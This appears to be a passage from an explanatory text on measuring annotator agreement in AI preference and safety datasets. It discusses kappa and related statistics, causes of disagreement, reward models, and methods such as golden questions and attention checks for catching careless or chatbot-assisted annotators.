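Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of poem pairs, and each picks the left-hand poem half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is $(0.73 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46$.

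Suppose two annotators label 200 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Each calls 90% of them safe, and they agree on 85%. Chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.85 - 0.82)/0.18$, or about 0.17. Kappa is low because each annotator flags 20 responses as unsafe but they disagree about 30, so both flag only five of the same responses. A developer who wants to train a model to avoid unsafe responses would have labels from two annotators who mostly disagree about which responses are unsafe.

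*PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should act on what they remember about a user, contains a more extreme case. Two annotators judged whether 400 requests were natural and answerable. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.01. They also judged whether a remembered preference applied to each situation, where about half the answers should be "no". Their raw agreement was only slightly higher, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985.

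A kappa near zero doesn't prove that the annotators judged the requests carelessly. Nearly all the requests may have been fine, and nine rejections are too few to tell. Adding more requests that deserve rejection would give a better test.

Cohen's kappa in its basic form, like its extension to larger groups, Fleiss' kappa, treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha can give more weight to large disagreements, and it also works when different people judged different items:

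$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Suppose annotators use all points of a five-point harm scale equally often, and two annotators rating the same item agree half the time and differ by one point otherwise. If researchers treat the five points as unrelated labels, $D_o$ is 0.5 and $D_e$ is 0.8, so alpha is 0.38. If they measure disagreement as the squared distance between ratings, $D_o$ is still 0.5 but $D_e$ is 4, so alpha is 0.88. The same ratings produce both values, so an alpha means little unless the researchers report how they measured disagreement.

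### Stable averages from people who disagree

The average of many reports can be stable even when individuals often disagree, because individual differences mostly cancel out. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer the rhymed goldfish poem. Two random annotators would agree only 52% of the time. But if a developer asks 400 annotators and splits them randomly into two halves, the share preferring the rhymed poem in each half will be between 53% and 67% about 19 times in 20.

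Split-half reliability measures this stability. Researchers divide the data into random halves, calculate the same averages from each and correlate the two sets. Averages from half the data are noisier than averages from all of it, so researchers usually adjust the correlation $\rho$ upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. The formula raises a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.95.

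A more general version of the formula predicts the reliability of an average over $k$ annotators from the correlation $r$ between two of them:

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Rastogi and colleagues found that the overall reliability between annotators in the DIVE image ratings was only 0.24. If that is roughly the correlation between two annotators' ratings, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.61, and the average of 25 has a reliability of 0.89. DIVE collected 20 to 30 or more ratings per image, so its averages are much more reliable than its individual ratings.

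*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the split-half reliability of preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers. Twelve annotators compared versions of 258 answers that differed only in where the advertisement appeared. The researchers split the conversations into random halves 100 times and estimated from each half how much people liked each of four positions. Reliability for overall preference was 0.975 when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't.

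These figures are high partly because each half reduces hundreds of comparisons to four numbers. The researchers also split the data by conversation rather than by annotator, so the same twelve annotators could contribute to both halves. If the group had an unusual taste in advertisements, that taste would appear in both halves and raise the correlation. Splitting by annotator would show how much the result depends on who took part.

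### Agreement figures since 2022

If the choices were evenly balanced, the 2022 agreement figures of 73% for InstructGPT and 63% for Anthropic correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.26.

Agreement in recent datasets is similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare ties. Qiu and colleagues also measured agreement between their annotators, who had repeated their own similarity ratings consistently.

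| Dataset | What annotators judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Which response is better | 73% | About 0.46, if balanced |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Which response is better (annotators against researchers) | 63% | About 0.26, if balanced |
| Lv and colleagues | Which research report is better | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Which answer is better, or a tie | Not given | 0.47 |
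| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of form, 1 to 5 | 84% within one point | 0.61 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of meaning, 1 to 5 | 82% within one point | 0.33 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Harmfulness of images, 1 to 5 | Not given | 0.24 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each request, which made the choices harder. The 0.47 figure excludes one of six annotators, who was dropped for agreeing less with the others, and this tends to raise agreement. In 63% of that study's disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68, so annotators disagreed more about whether a difference mattered than about which answer was better.

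Agreement also depends on the subject. Among the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. AI judges also disagree with one another. When Ai and colleagues gave their advertising comparisons to eight leading models, the average kappa between two models was about 0.4.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between their experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. Their model predicted 65.7% of the held-out labels, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. I don't think this follows, because the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

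Two different groups of experts would produce the same 71.4% agreement. In the first, 83% of experts favour the better report in every pair. In the second, experts are unanimous on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. A perfect model could match the majority of three experts 92% of the time in the first group but only 71% in the second. The share of unanimous labels doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, because it would be 57% in both, and the observed share was 57.8%.

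### High agreement on different definitions

Annotators can raise their agreement by settling on shared rules, but another team may settle on different ones. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia et al., 2023) tested this with six pairs of researchers. All pairs had the same chatbot responses and one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair rated 50 responses at a time on these criteria, discussed their differences for up to half an hour, and aimed for an average kappa of 0.7 before writing guidelines for other annotators.

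The two pairs that reached the target had to rate the same responses again after each discussion until they agreed, while the other four pairs rated new responses each time and never reached it. Some of the successful pairs' agreement may therefore have come from remembering their earlier decisions. Their kappas also fell when they started a new set.

The pairs had come to interpret the same criteria differently. One of the successful pairs judged information content by how specific a response was, while the other judged it by length and factual accuracy. Two of the remaining pairs judged humanlikeness without considering the conversation, so a response that merely copied the user's words could score well. Two others gave such responses lower scores. Appropriateness was the only criterion that everyone interpreted in much the same way.

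The differences carried over to paid annotators. Lee and colleagues recruited people who had matched the researchers well in a trial and gave each of them one pair's guidelines. On humanlikeness, kappa was 0.19 among people using the first successful pair's guidelines and 0.30 among those using the second's, but only 0.09 between the two groups. On appropriateness, kappa between the groups was 0.37, the same as within the first group.

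The researchers who rated the responses were co-authors of the paper, and six pairs is a small sample. Still, the study suggests a useful check for preference data. Two teams can independently write instructions for "helpful" and compare the resulting labels, which could expose a misreading that everyone on one team shares.

### What divides annotators

Low agreement doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Public preference datasets used to contain one judgement per pair or a merged label, which hid the disagreements. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained and released the individual judgements from two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated each response separately.

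The researchers counted a pair of responses as divided if annotators preferred different ones, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

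| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
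| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Visible errors contributed to only 14% of disagreements between annotators in one dataset and 24% in the other. In one disagreement without a visible error, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both responses are reasonable, but annotators wanted different amounts of detail.

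Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error, but their method can't quite establish this. The "errors" in their table are mostly faults in the responses, not mistakes by annotators, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. If an annotator had clicked at random on the two necklace answers, the obvious difference in length would have made the result look like a disagreement about detail. The categories also leave room for judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, their kappas were just under 0.6. Giving the same annotators some of the divided pairs again would show how much of the disagreement persists.

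### How reward models treat divided pairs

Whatever its cause, disagreement between annotators should affect what a reward model learns. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's reported preference. They then measured how strongly each model's predictions favoured the response it scored higher in new pairs. The figures for MultiPref are average predicted probabilities.

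| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every report |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Annotators divided | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Annotators divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. The average probabilities correspond to score gaps of about 1.4 and 1.3. Majority labels make this likely, because a pair that splits three to one looks the same in the training data as a unanimous one. Training on every report made the model less confident about all pairs, but it still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. HelpSteer2 showed a similar pattern, with slightly lower confidence on divided pairs.

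Zhang and colleagues had the model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so a response that some people love and others dislike gets a wide range. This improved the detection of pairs that annotators disagreed on by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Annotators' individual reports are therefore worth keeping, but the model also needs a way to represent the disagreement in them.

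### Inferring each annotator's rules

Annotators' explanations for their disagreements take time to write and, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, may not give the real reasons. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels and call the results Annotator Policy Models.

The method starts with a list of concepts that might matter for safety. GPT-4o read texts from a public safety dataset and listed relevant words and phrases, and the researchers merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marks which concepts appear in each text. The marks are meant to record facts, such as whether a text mentions a weapon, regardless of whether an annotator would object.

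Next, the researchers fit a simple model to each annotator's safe and unsafe labels. One version adds up points for the concepts present in a text. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it contains a slur". In both, a text counts as safe unless some concept makes it unsafe. Because every model uses the same concepts, the researchers can compare two annotators by listing the rules that appear in only one annotator's model.

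The researchers first tested the method on five AI annotators. The fitted models predicted between 71% and 83% of labels on new texts, depending on the annotator and dataset. That is good for such simple rules, but some of the rule-based models identified only about half of the texts that the annotator had called unsafe. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method correctly recovered the difference.

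The researchers also edited texts to test whether the rules contain the annotator's reasons, because predicting labels doesn't show this. They took a text that an annotator had called unsafe, identified the concepts responsible according to the fitted model, and had GPT-4o remove them with as few changes as possible. If the model was right, the annotator should now call the text safe. The annotator's label matched the model's prediction for most of the edited texts.

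This test is useful but not demanding, because replacing a dangerous chemical with a harmless one would change most annotators' labels, whatever their particular rules. Some edits merely added a disclaimer. The annotators were AI models, so the test also doesn't show that the method finds people's reasons.

### Mistakes, vague policies and differing values

The researchers then applied the method to people, using the DICES conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, which safety experts also labelled. Oesterling and colleagues compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels and found three common differences.

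Some annotators called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. The researchers classify this as a mistake in carrying out the task, which was to judge the chatbot's response. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and a third group objected when it asked friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts had called both kinds of response safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers attribute these disagreements to an ambiguous policy.

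Oesterling and colleagues add a third cause, differing values, so their list roughly matches Harvey and colleagues' errors, ambiguity and subjectivity. The causes are hard to tell apart, though. Someone who objects when a chatbot changes the subject after a racist remark may have had no guidance on the point, or may believe that letting racism pass is harmful. Writing a clearer policy would mean deciding whether that person is right. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, and also that their method identifies what annotators disagree about but not why.

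Aroyo and colleagues describe the form as highlighting the chatbot's last turn for annotators to judge, but they also describe its questions as checking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content or unfair bias. If the form used similar wording, annotators who judged the whole conversation had a reasonable excuse for their apparent mistake. Carelessness may also explain some of the mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, whereas Oesterling and colleagues report using all 123.

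A follow-up with the same annotators could help distinguish the causes of disagreement. Developers could show each annotator the conversation again with a reminder to judge only the chatbot's response. If the label changes, the annotator had probably misunderstood the task. If it doesn't, developers could then explain that a response that changes the subject counts as safe. An annotator who then changes the label but still considers the response harmful has understood the policy and disagrees with it.

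### Differences between demographic groups

If annotators' values differ, who is in the pool may affect the labels. Aroyo and colleagues recruited people of different ages, genders and ethnicities for DICES. After removing careless annotators, they had 104 people, with 13 to 25 in each ethnic group. Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine annotators agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a standard reliability measure. On two other measures, including the share of people who gave the most popular answer, White annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least.

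Oesterling and colleagues looked for differences in what groups of annotators objected to. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators treated this as unsafe medical advice, but those with a high school education or less did not. These examples don't establish how much the groups differ in general.

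DIVE was better designed for measuring differences between demographic groups, because the researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues report the chance that someone from one group gives a higher harm rating than someone from another, so 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
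|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 55% | 52% |
| Black annotators higher than White annotators | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z higher than Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are all statistically significant but small. Knowing that an annotator is a woman barely helps predict how she will rate a particular image. Combinations of characteristics matter somewhat more. Young Black annotators agreed with each other about 39% more than with people outside their group, compared with 12% for Black annotators as a whole. Some groups, such as older Latinx annotators, agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

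Small differences can still change labels near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators from one group and compared them with panels of five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black annotators each flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panels were likely to pass, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. The researchers had chosen images on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary data.

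The images also had labels from annotators trained in safety policy, who missed many of the bias problems that the broader group reported. Training may have made these annotators less sensitive to bias, but their backgrounds could also explain the difference, and Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about them to check this.

### Majority votes and divided labels

Developers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This works well when annotators apply a clear rule correctly most of the time and make their mistakes independently. Voting also makes sense when annotators have authority to set policy, since a chatbot has to respond somehow and voting is a familiar way for a group to decide.

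Majority voting is a poor record of what people prefer. If annotators split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should correct a user who believes the Earth is flat, a majority vote among five annotators per conversation will favor the larger side in 68% of conversations. With 101 annotators, it will do so in about 98%. Adding annotators therefore makes the labels look more unanimous, even though opinion hasn't changed.

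Keeping every report preserves the 60–40 division, but it also preserves careless clicks and misunderstandings, so developers have to deal with those first and then still decide what the chatbot should do. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules from under-represented groups to those learned from the majority, so that the combined rules flag anything that at least one group considers harmful. Adding rules can only make the policy stricter, because their models contain only reasons to call something unsafe. A group that considers a slang term harmless, or finds refusals insulting, would have no way to loosen the policy.

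The best remedy depends on why annotators disagree.

| Cause | A sign of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or a misunderstood task | The label changes after a reminder | Retrain the annotator and repeat the item, then take a majority vote |
| Ambiguous policy | Disagreement centres on one kind of case that the policy doesn't settle | Decide the case, rewrite the policy and label those items again |
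| Ambiguous request | The responses answer different readings of it | Add context, or reward the chatbot for asking what the user meant |
| Taste in style | Annotators divide over length or format | Keep the individual reports and let users choose |
| Differing values | The division remains under clear instructions | Keep the individual reports, recruit the people affected and decide openly whose view counts |
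| Nearly equal responses | One annotator reports a tie and another a preference | Allow ties and train the scores to be close |

Rewriting the policy can also hide a difference in values. If the developers declare that changing the subject is safe, annotators who think it harmful will learn to label it safe, and kappa will rise even though no one has changed their mind. Also asking annotators what they would choose without the rule, as suggested for the phone example, would record that disagreement.

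## Detecting and discouraging careless answers

A developer can see which of two poems an annotator chose but not whether the annotator read both. Clicking without reading takes a few seconds and, unless someone checks, pays as well as careful work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) includes an interview with a contractor for several AI companies who admitted either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. Developers try to exclude such people before the work starts, and then check the annotators they hire.

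### Screening and training

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT is a well-documented early example. Applicants came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers collected four kinds of evidence about them:

- Applicants flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
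- They ranked several responses to the same request, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote responses to sensitive requests that called for tact, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement for both flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 for writing. For legal reasons OpenAI couldn't hire by demographic group, so it used the last question to build a team that could recognise offence to many groups. The researchers used their judgement to make the final selection from anonymised results.

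A test like this keeps out people who guess. Someone who tosses a coin for each of 40 pairs will reach 75% agreement only about once in 900 attempts. But the test measures how people work when a job depends on the result, and they may work differently three weeks later.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) therefore added training and a long trial when selecting people to judge document summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Applicants had to be in the United States, with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They studied definitions and examples of six criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and then explained the instructions in their own words. Next they judged three summaries, one of which contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore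 the task and select particular answers. Those who made at most one mistake, judged against the researchers' own ratings, went on to an endurance test of about an hour.

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Accepted the endurance test | 19 |
| Finished it | 12 |

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each annotator found. The 62 people who failed the attention check all had nearly perfect approval rates, so a high approval rate on a platform is weak evidence that someone will answer carefully.

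The twelve annotators who passed the screening agreed with each other fairly well. Their best-matched pair had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the best pair among three specialists who did the same task. The comparison favors the larger group, because its best pair was picked from 66 rather than three. On some of the later work, the twelve also matched expert judgements less well than the researchers had hoped. The screening rejected 94% of applicants, but one of the twelve it accepted was probably skimming, since they had submitted most batches faster than a typical reader could finish the document.

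Screening also assumes that the person who passes the test will do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training platforms. A buyer can start work under the name of someone who has already passed.

### Attention checks and removal

The simplest safeguard during annotation is to insert attention checks throughout. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), annotators labelled posts about well-being in batches of 30, and three posts in each batch told them which label to select. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. This rule catches people who read almost nothing, but it can miss people who skim. An annotator who reads half the posts, and picks the wrong label on every check they haven't read, would avoid exclusion half the time.

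*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recruited annotators through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, for about half an hour's work at $14 an hour. It removed 151 of their 972 judgements (15.5%) because the response pair was incomplete, the annotator had failed an attention check, or the annotator had behaved abnormally in some other way. The paper gives only the total for all three reasons, so the share removed for carelessness may be much smaller.

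Other projects have far larger losses. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowdworkers but still pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples in a pilot and were somewhat more accurate, though the pilot was too small to show a reliable difference.

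### Golden questions and hidden effort

An annotator can learn to spot an instruction like "select the first option" without reading anything else. A golden question, whose answer the developer already knows, is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary item.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out what such questions can reveal about effort. In one version of their model, the annotator judges a fraction $\theta$ of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The developer can't see $\theta$. If careful annotators give the expected answer to an item with probability $p$, this annotator gives it with probability

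$$P(\text{expected answer}) = \theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

Suppose an annotator judges 60% of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. If 95% of careful annotators get an item right, this annotator gets it right with probability $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. Random picking is harder to detect on an item that divides careful annotators 55 to 45, because it lowers the probability of choosing the majority answer only from 55% to 53%.

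| Effort | Expected answer on a 95% item | Majority answer on a 55/45 item |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 55% |
| 60% | 77% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

To estimate effort from $n$ golden questions of equal difficulty, the developer turns the formula round:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{share correct} - 0.5}{p - 0.5}$$

An annotator who answers 77 out of 100 of the 95% questions correctly has an estimated effort of $0.27/0.45$, or 60%. Allowing for luck, the true figure is probably between 42% and 78%. With only 20 questions, the range would be about 20% to 100%. Matching the precision of 100 of the 95% questions would take more than 11,000 of the 55/45 questions.

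The effort estimate also depends on how the developer models carelessness. In a second model from Liu and colleagues, lower effort shrinks every score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, much as the reliability parameter does for inconsistent annotators. At 60% effort, this model predicts 85% correct answers on the clear items, compared with 77% under the coin-toss model. A developer who sees 85% would therefore infer 60% effort from this model but 78% from the coin-toss model. Both models rank annotators in the same order, so the developer can use either to decide whom to keep.

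Writing golden questions by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find candidates. The model predicts which response is preferred in each unlabelled pair, and the developer selects the pairs where the predicted probability is furthest from 50%. When they tested an existing reward model on six preference datasets, its predictions for the 10% of pairs about which it was most certain matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time in most datasets. Some of the mismatches must be the model's mistakes, so the researchers suggest that human experts check the selected questions to avoid docking annotators' pay for correct answers. They recommend using from a few tens of questions up to a hundred, because a small set is vulnerable to annotators who work out which questions are the test.

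### A bonus for passing

The developer can then pay everyone a base rate and add a bonus for those who pass. Suppose there are 20 golden questions of the 95% kind and the pass mark is 18. An annotator working at full effort passes 92% of the time, while one at 60% effort passes 13% of the time. With a £10 bonus, full effort earns about £8 more on average. Reading carefully is the better choice for an annotator who would accept less than that for the extra time and tedium.

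A longer test could make the bonus nearly perfect if an annotator's effort were fixed and comfortably above the pass mark. The chance of failing through bad luck would then fall exponentially as the developer added questions. If 100 questions left a 10% chance of an unlucky failure, 400 would leave about 0.01%.

But annotators can adapt to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 86% correct, and an annotator considers cutting their effort from 100% to 85%. With 100 questions, they would pass about 80% of the time, which may be too risky. With 1,000 questions, they would pass about 99% of the time, so the longer test makes it safer to do just enough work to pass. To prevent this, the developer has to raise the pass mark until it is close to the performance of someone working as hard as the developer wants, but then even annotators who work that hard will sometimes fail through bad luck.

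Liu and colleagues prove that a well-designed bonus can keep effort at the desired level while the variance of the result (the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of failing) shrinks in line with $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. They also prove that in some cases no bonus scheme can do better. At this rate, going from 100 to 400 golden questions reduces the variance by only a little more than half. The remaining uncertainty raises the developer's costs because most people want more money to accept uncertain pay.

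The theorem assumes that annotators know the rule, can judge how their effort affects their chances, and choose the effort that suits them best. That seems unlikely for someone doing a single half-hour task, but more plausible for people who spend months on one project and discuss it with colleagues. Annotators' aversion to risk also matters, because if they cared only about their average pay, a single golden question with a large enough bonus would be enough in theory.

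### An experiment with realistic and obvious checks

Liu and colleagues also compared golden questions with ordinary attention checks. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, and each judged which response was safer in nine pairs from the Peking University dataset. Two of the pairs, selected by a reward model, were checks. Half the participants saw these two pairs unaltered, as golden questions. The other half saw them with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone received £1 and could earn another £0.50 by getting both checks right.

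The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated better annotators from worse ones more clearly, as the researchers had expected. But each person judged only seven ordinary pairs, so a gap of 11 points is less than one question. With 45 people in each half, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

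The added instructions may also have flagged careful participants. One instruction told participants to select a response that recommended posting hurtful comments about an ex-partner, although the task was to choose the safer response. Someone who compared the two responses carefully but skimmed the end of the prompt would have failed the check. A realistic golden question doesn't create this conflict, which is a good reason to prefer it whatever the size of the gap.

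Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so there was no group without one for comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, which is the effect the theory is about. It tested whether the checks identify careful annotators.

### What clear-cut questions miss

Golden questions need obvious answers, so they mainly test whether someone is paying attention. An annotator may reject a response that explains how to smuggle weapons, then choose at random whenever a pair requires thought. This person would get about 95% of the golden questions right and have an estimated effort of 100%. The seven ordinary pairs in the Prolific experiment also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show whether passing predicts careful work on difficult pairs. An annotator who votes dishonestly only on contested topics would also pass. Paying for care on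 those topics requires a method that doesn't depend on known answers, such as comparing annotators' reports with one another.

If a reward model chooses the questions, annotators earn the bonus by agreeing with that model. Suppose the model has learned to overrate long responses. Some of its most confident predictions will favour a response partly because it is long, and annotators who prefer the shorter one will lose money or their jobs. The next reward model is then trained on the remaining annotators' reports, so it overrates long responses too. Experts who check the list can remove wrong answers, but they won't see the pairs that the model didn't select.

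Screening people for agreement with the researchers has a similar effect on whose views a developer collects. Suppose 30% of the test items are contested and applicants belong to two camps. Both camps get 95% of the clear items right, but on the contested ones the first camp sides with the researchers 95% of the time and the second only 5%. The first camp's overall agreement is 95%. The second camp's is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05$, or 68%, so most of its members fall below a cutoff of 75%, however carefully they work. Someone from the first camp who tosses a coin on 60% of items would also score 68%, so a developer can't tell careless answers from careful disagreement by the score alone.

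This does little harm if annotators are there to apply the company's judgement, as OpenAI's were. A developer who wants to learn what different people think could instead screen only on items that careful people answer the same way, whatever their views.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also avoid the work by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The developer then pays human prices for AI feedback that would cost far less to buy directly. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reported that contributors to a Scale AI project for Google submitted gibberish and GPT-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Conventional checks offer limited protection, because chatbots can also answer clear-cut golden questions easily. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that autonomous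 AI agents can now pass nearly all such checks.

The best direct measurement suggests that AI-assisted answers are rare on at least one platform. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them by time to 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT contributed to answers in 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, averaging about 217 each, compared with fewer than seven for the other 387 workers.

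The figure may be too low, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises it. An AI model identified the affected submissions, and it agreed reasonably well with a human check of 100 cases (kappa 0.76). The rate for preference annotation may also differ from that of the average Prolific study, because workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing long chatbot responses is often both.

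Chatbot use appears to be much more common on MTurk than on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms in summer 2025. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants of using a chatbot. These estimates are based on participants' own admissions and on copying and pasting, so they aren't proof, but the difference is too large to be an artifact of the method.

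Fully automated respondents are a separate threat, and estimates of how common they are conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of cases on MTurk but in 1% or fewer on the other platforms. It found that differences in quality between human respondents were a much bigger problem. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those failures may come from careless humans, since people taking a survey at home are probably less attentive than people in a laboratory.

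Platforms are getting better at catching AI agents. In February 2026, Prolific launched a check that looks for non-human behaviour on every question of a study, according to its chief executive, Phelim Bradley. In a test led by a Prolific employee, the check identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The check would probably miss a person who reads a chatbot's verdict in another window and then clicks the button, because the clicking is human.

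### Signs of chatbot use and their limits

Most methods for catching people who consult chatbots rely on written text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers and found that 44% had noticed chatbot use in their crowdsourced data. Those researchers most often relied on distinctive writing style and unusually fast completion. Xu and Malkin's results cast doubt on speed as a sign of chatbot use. Their suspected users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

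Copying and pasting was a more useful sign of chatbot use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted text as many times as there were open questions. When they disabled copy and paste on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

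Simple comprehension questions still have some value. Only 67% of the suspected chatbot users answered one correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot only for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. If annotators behave the same way, golden questions would still catch many of them.

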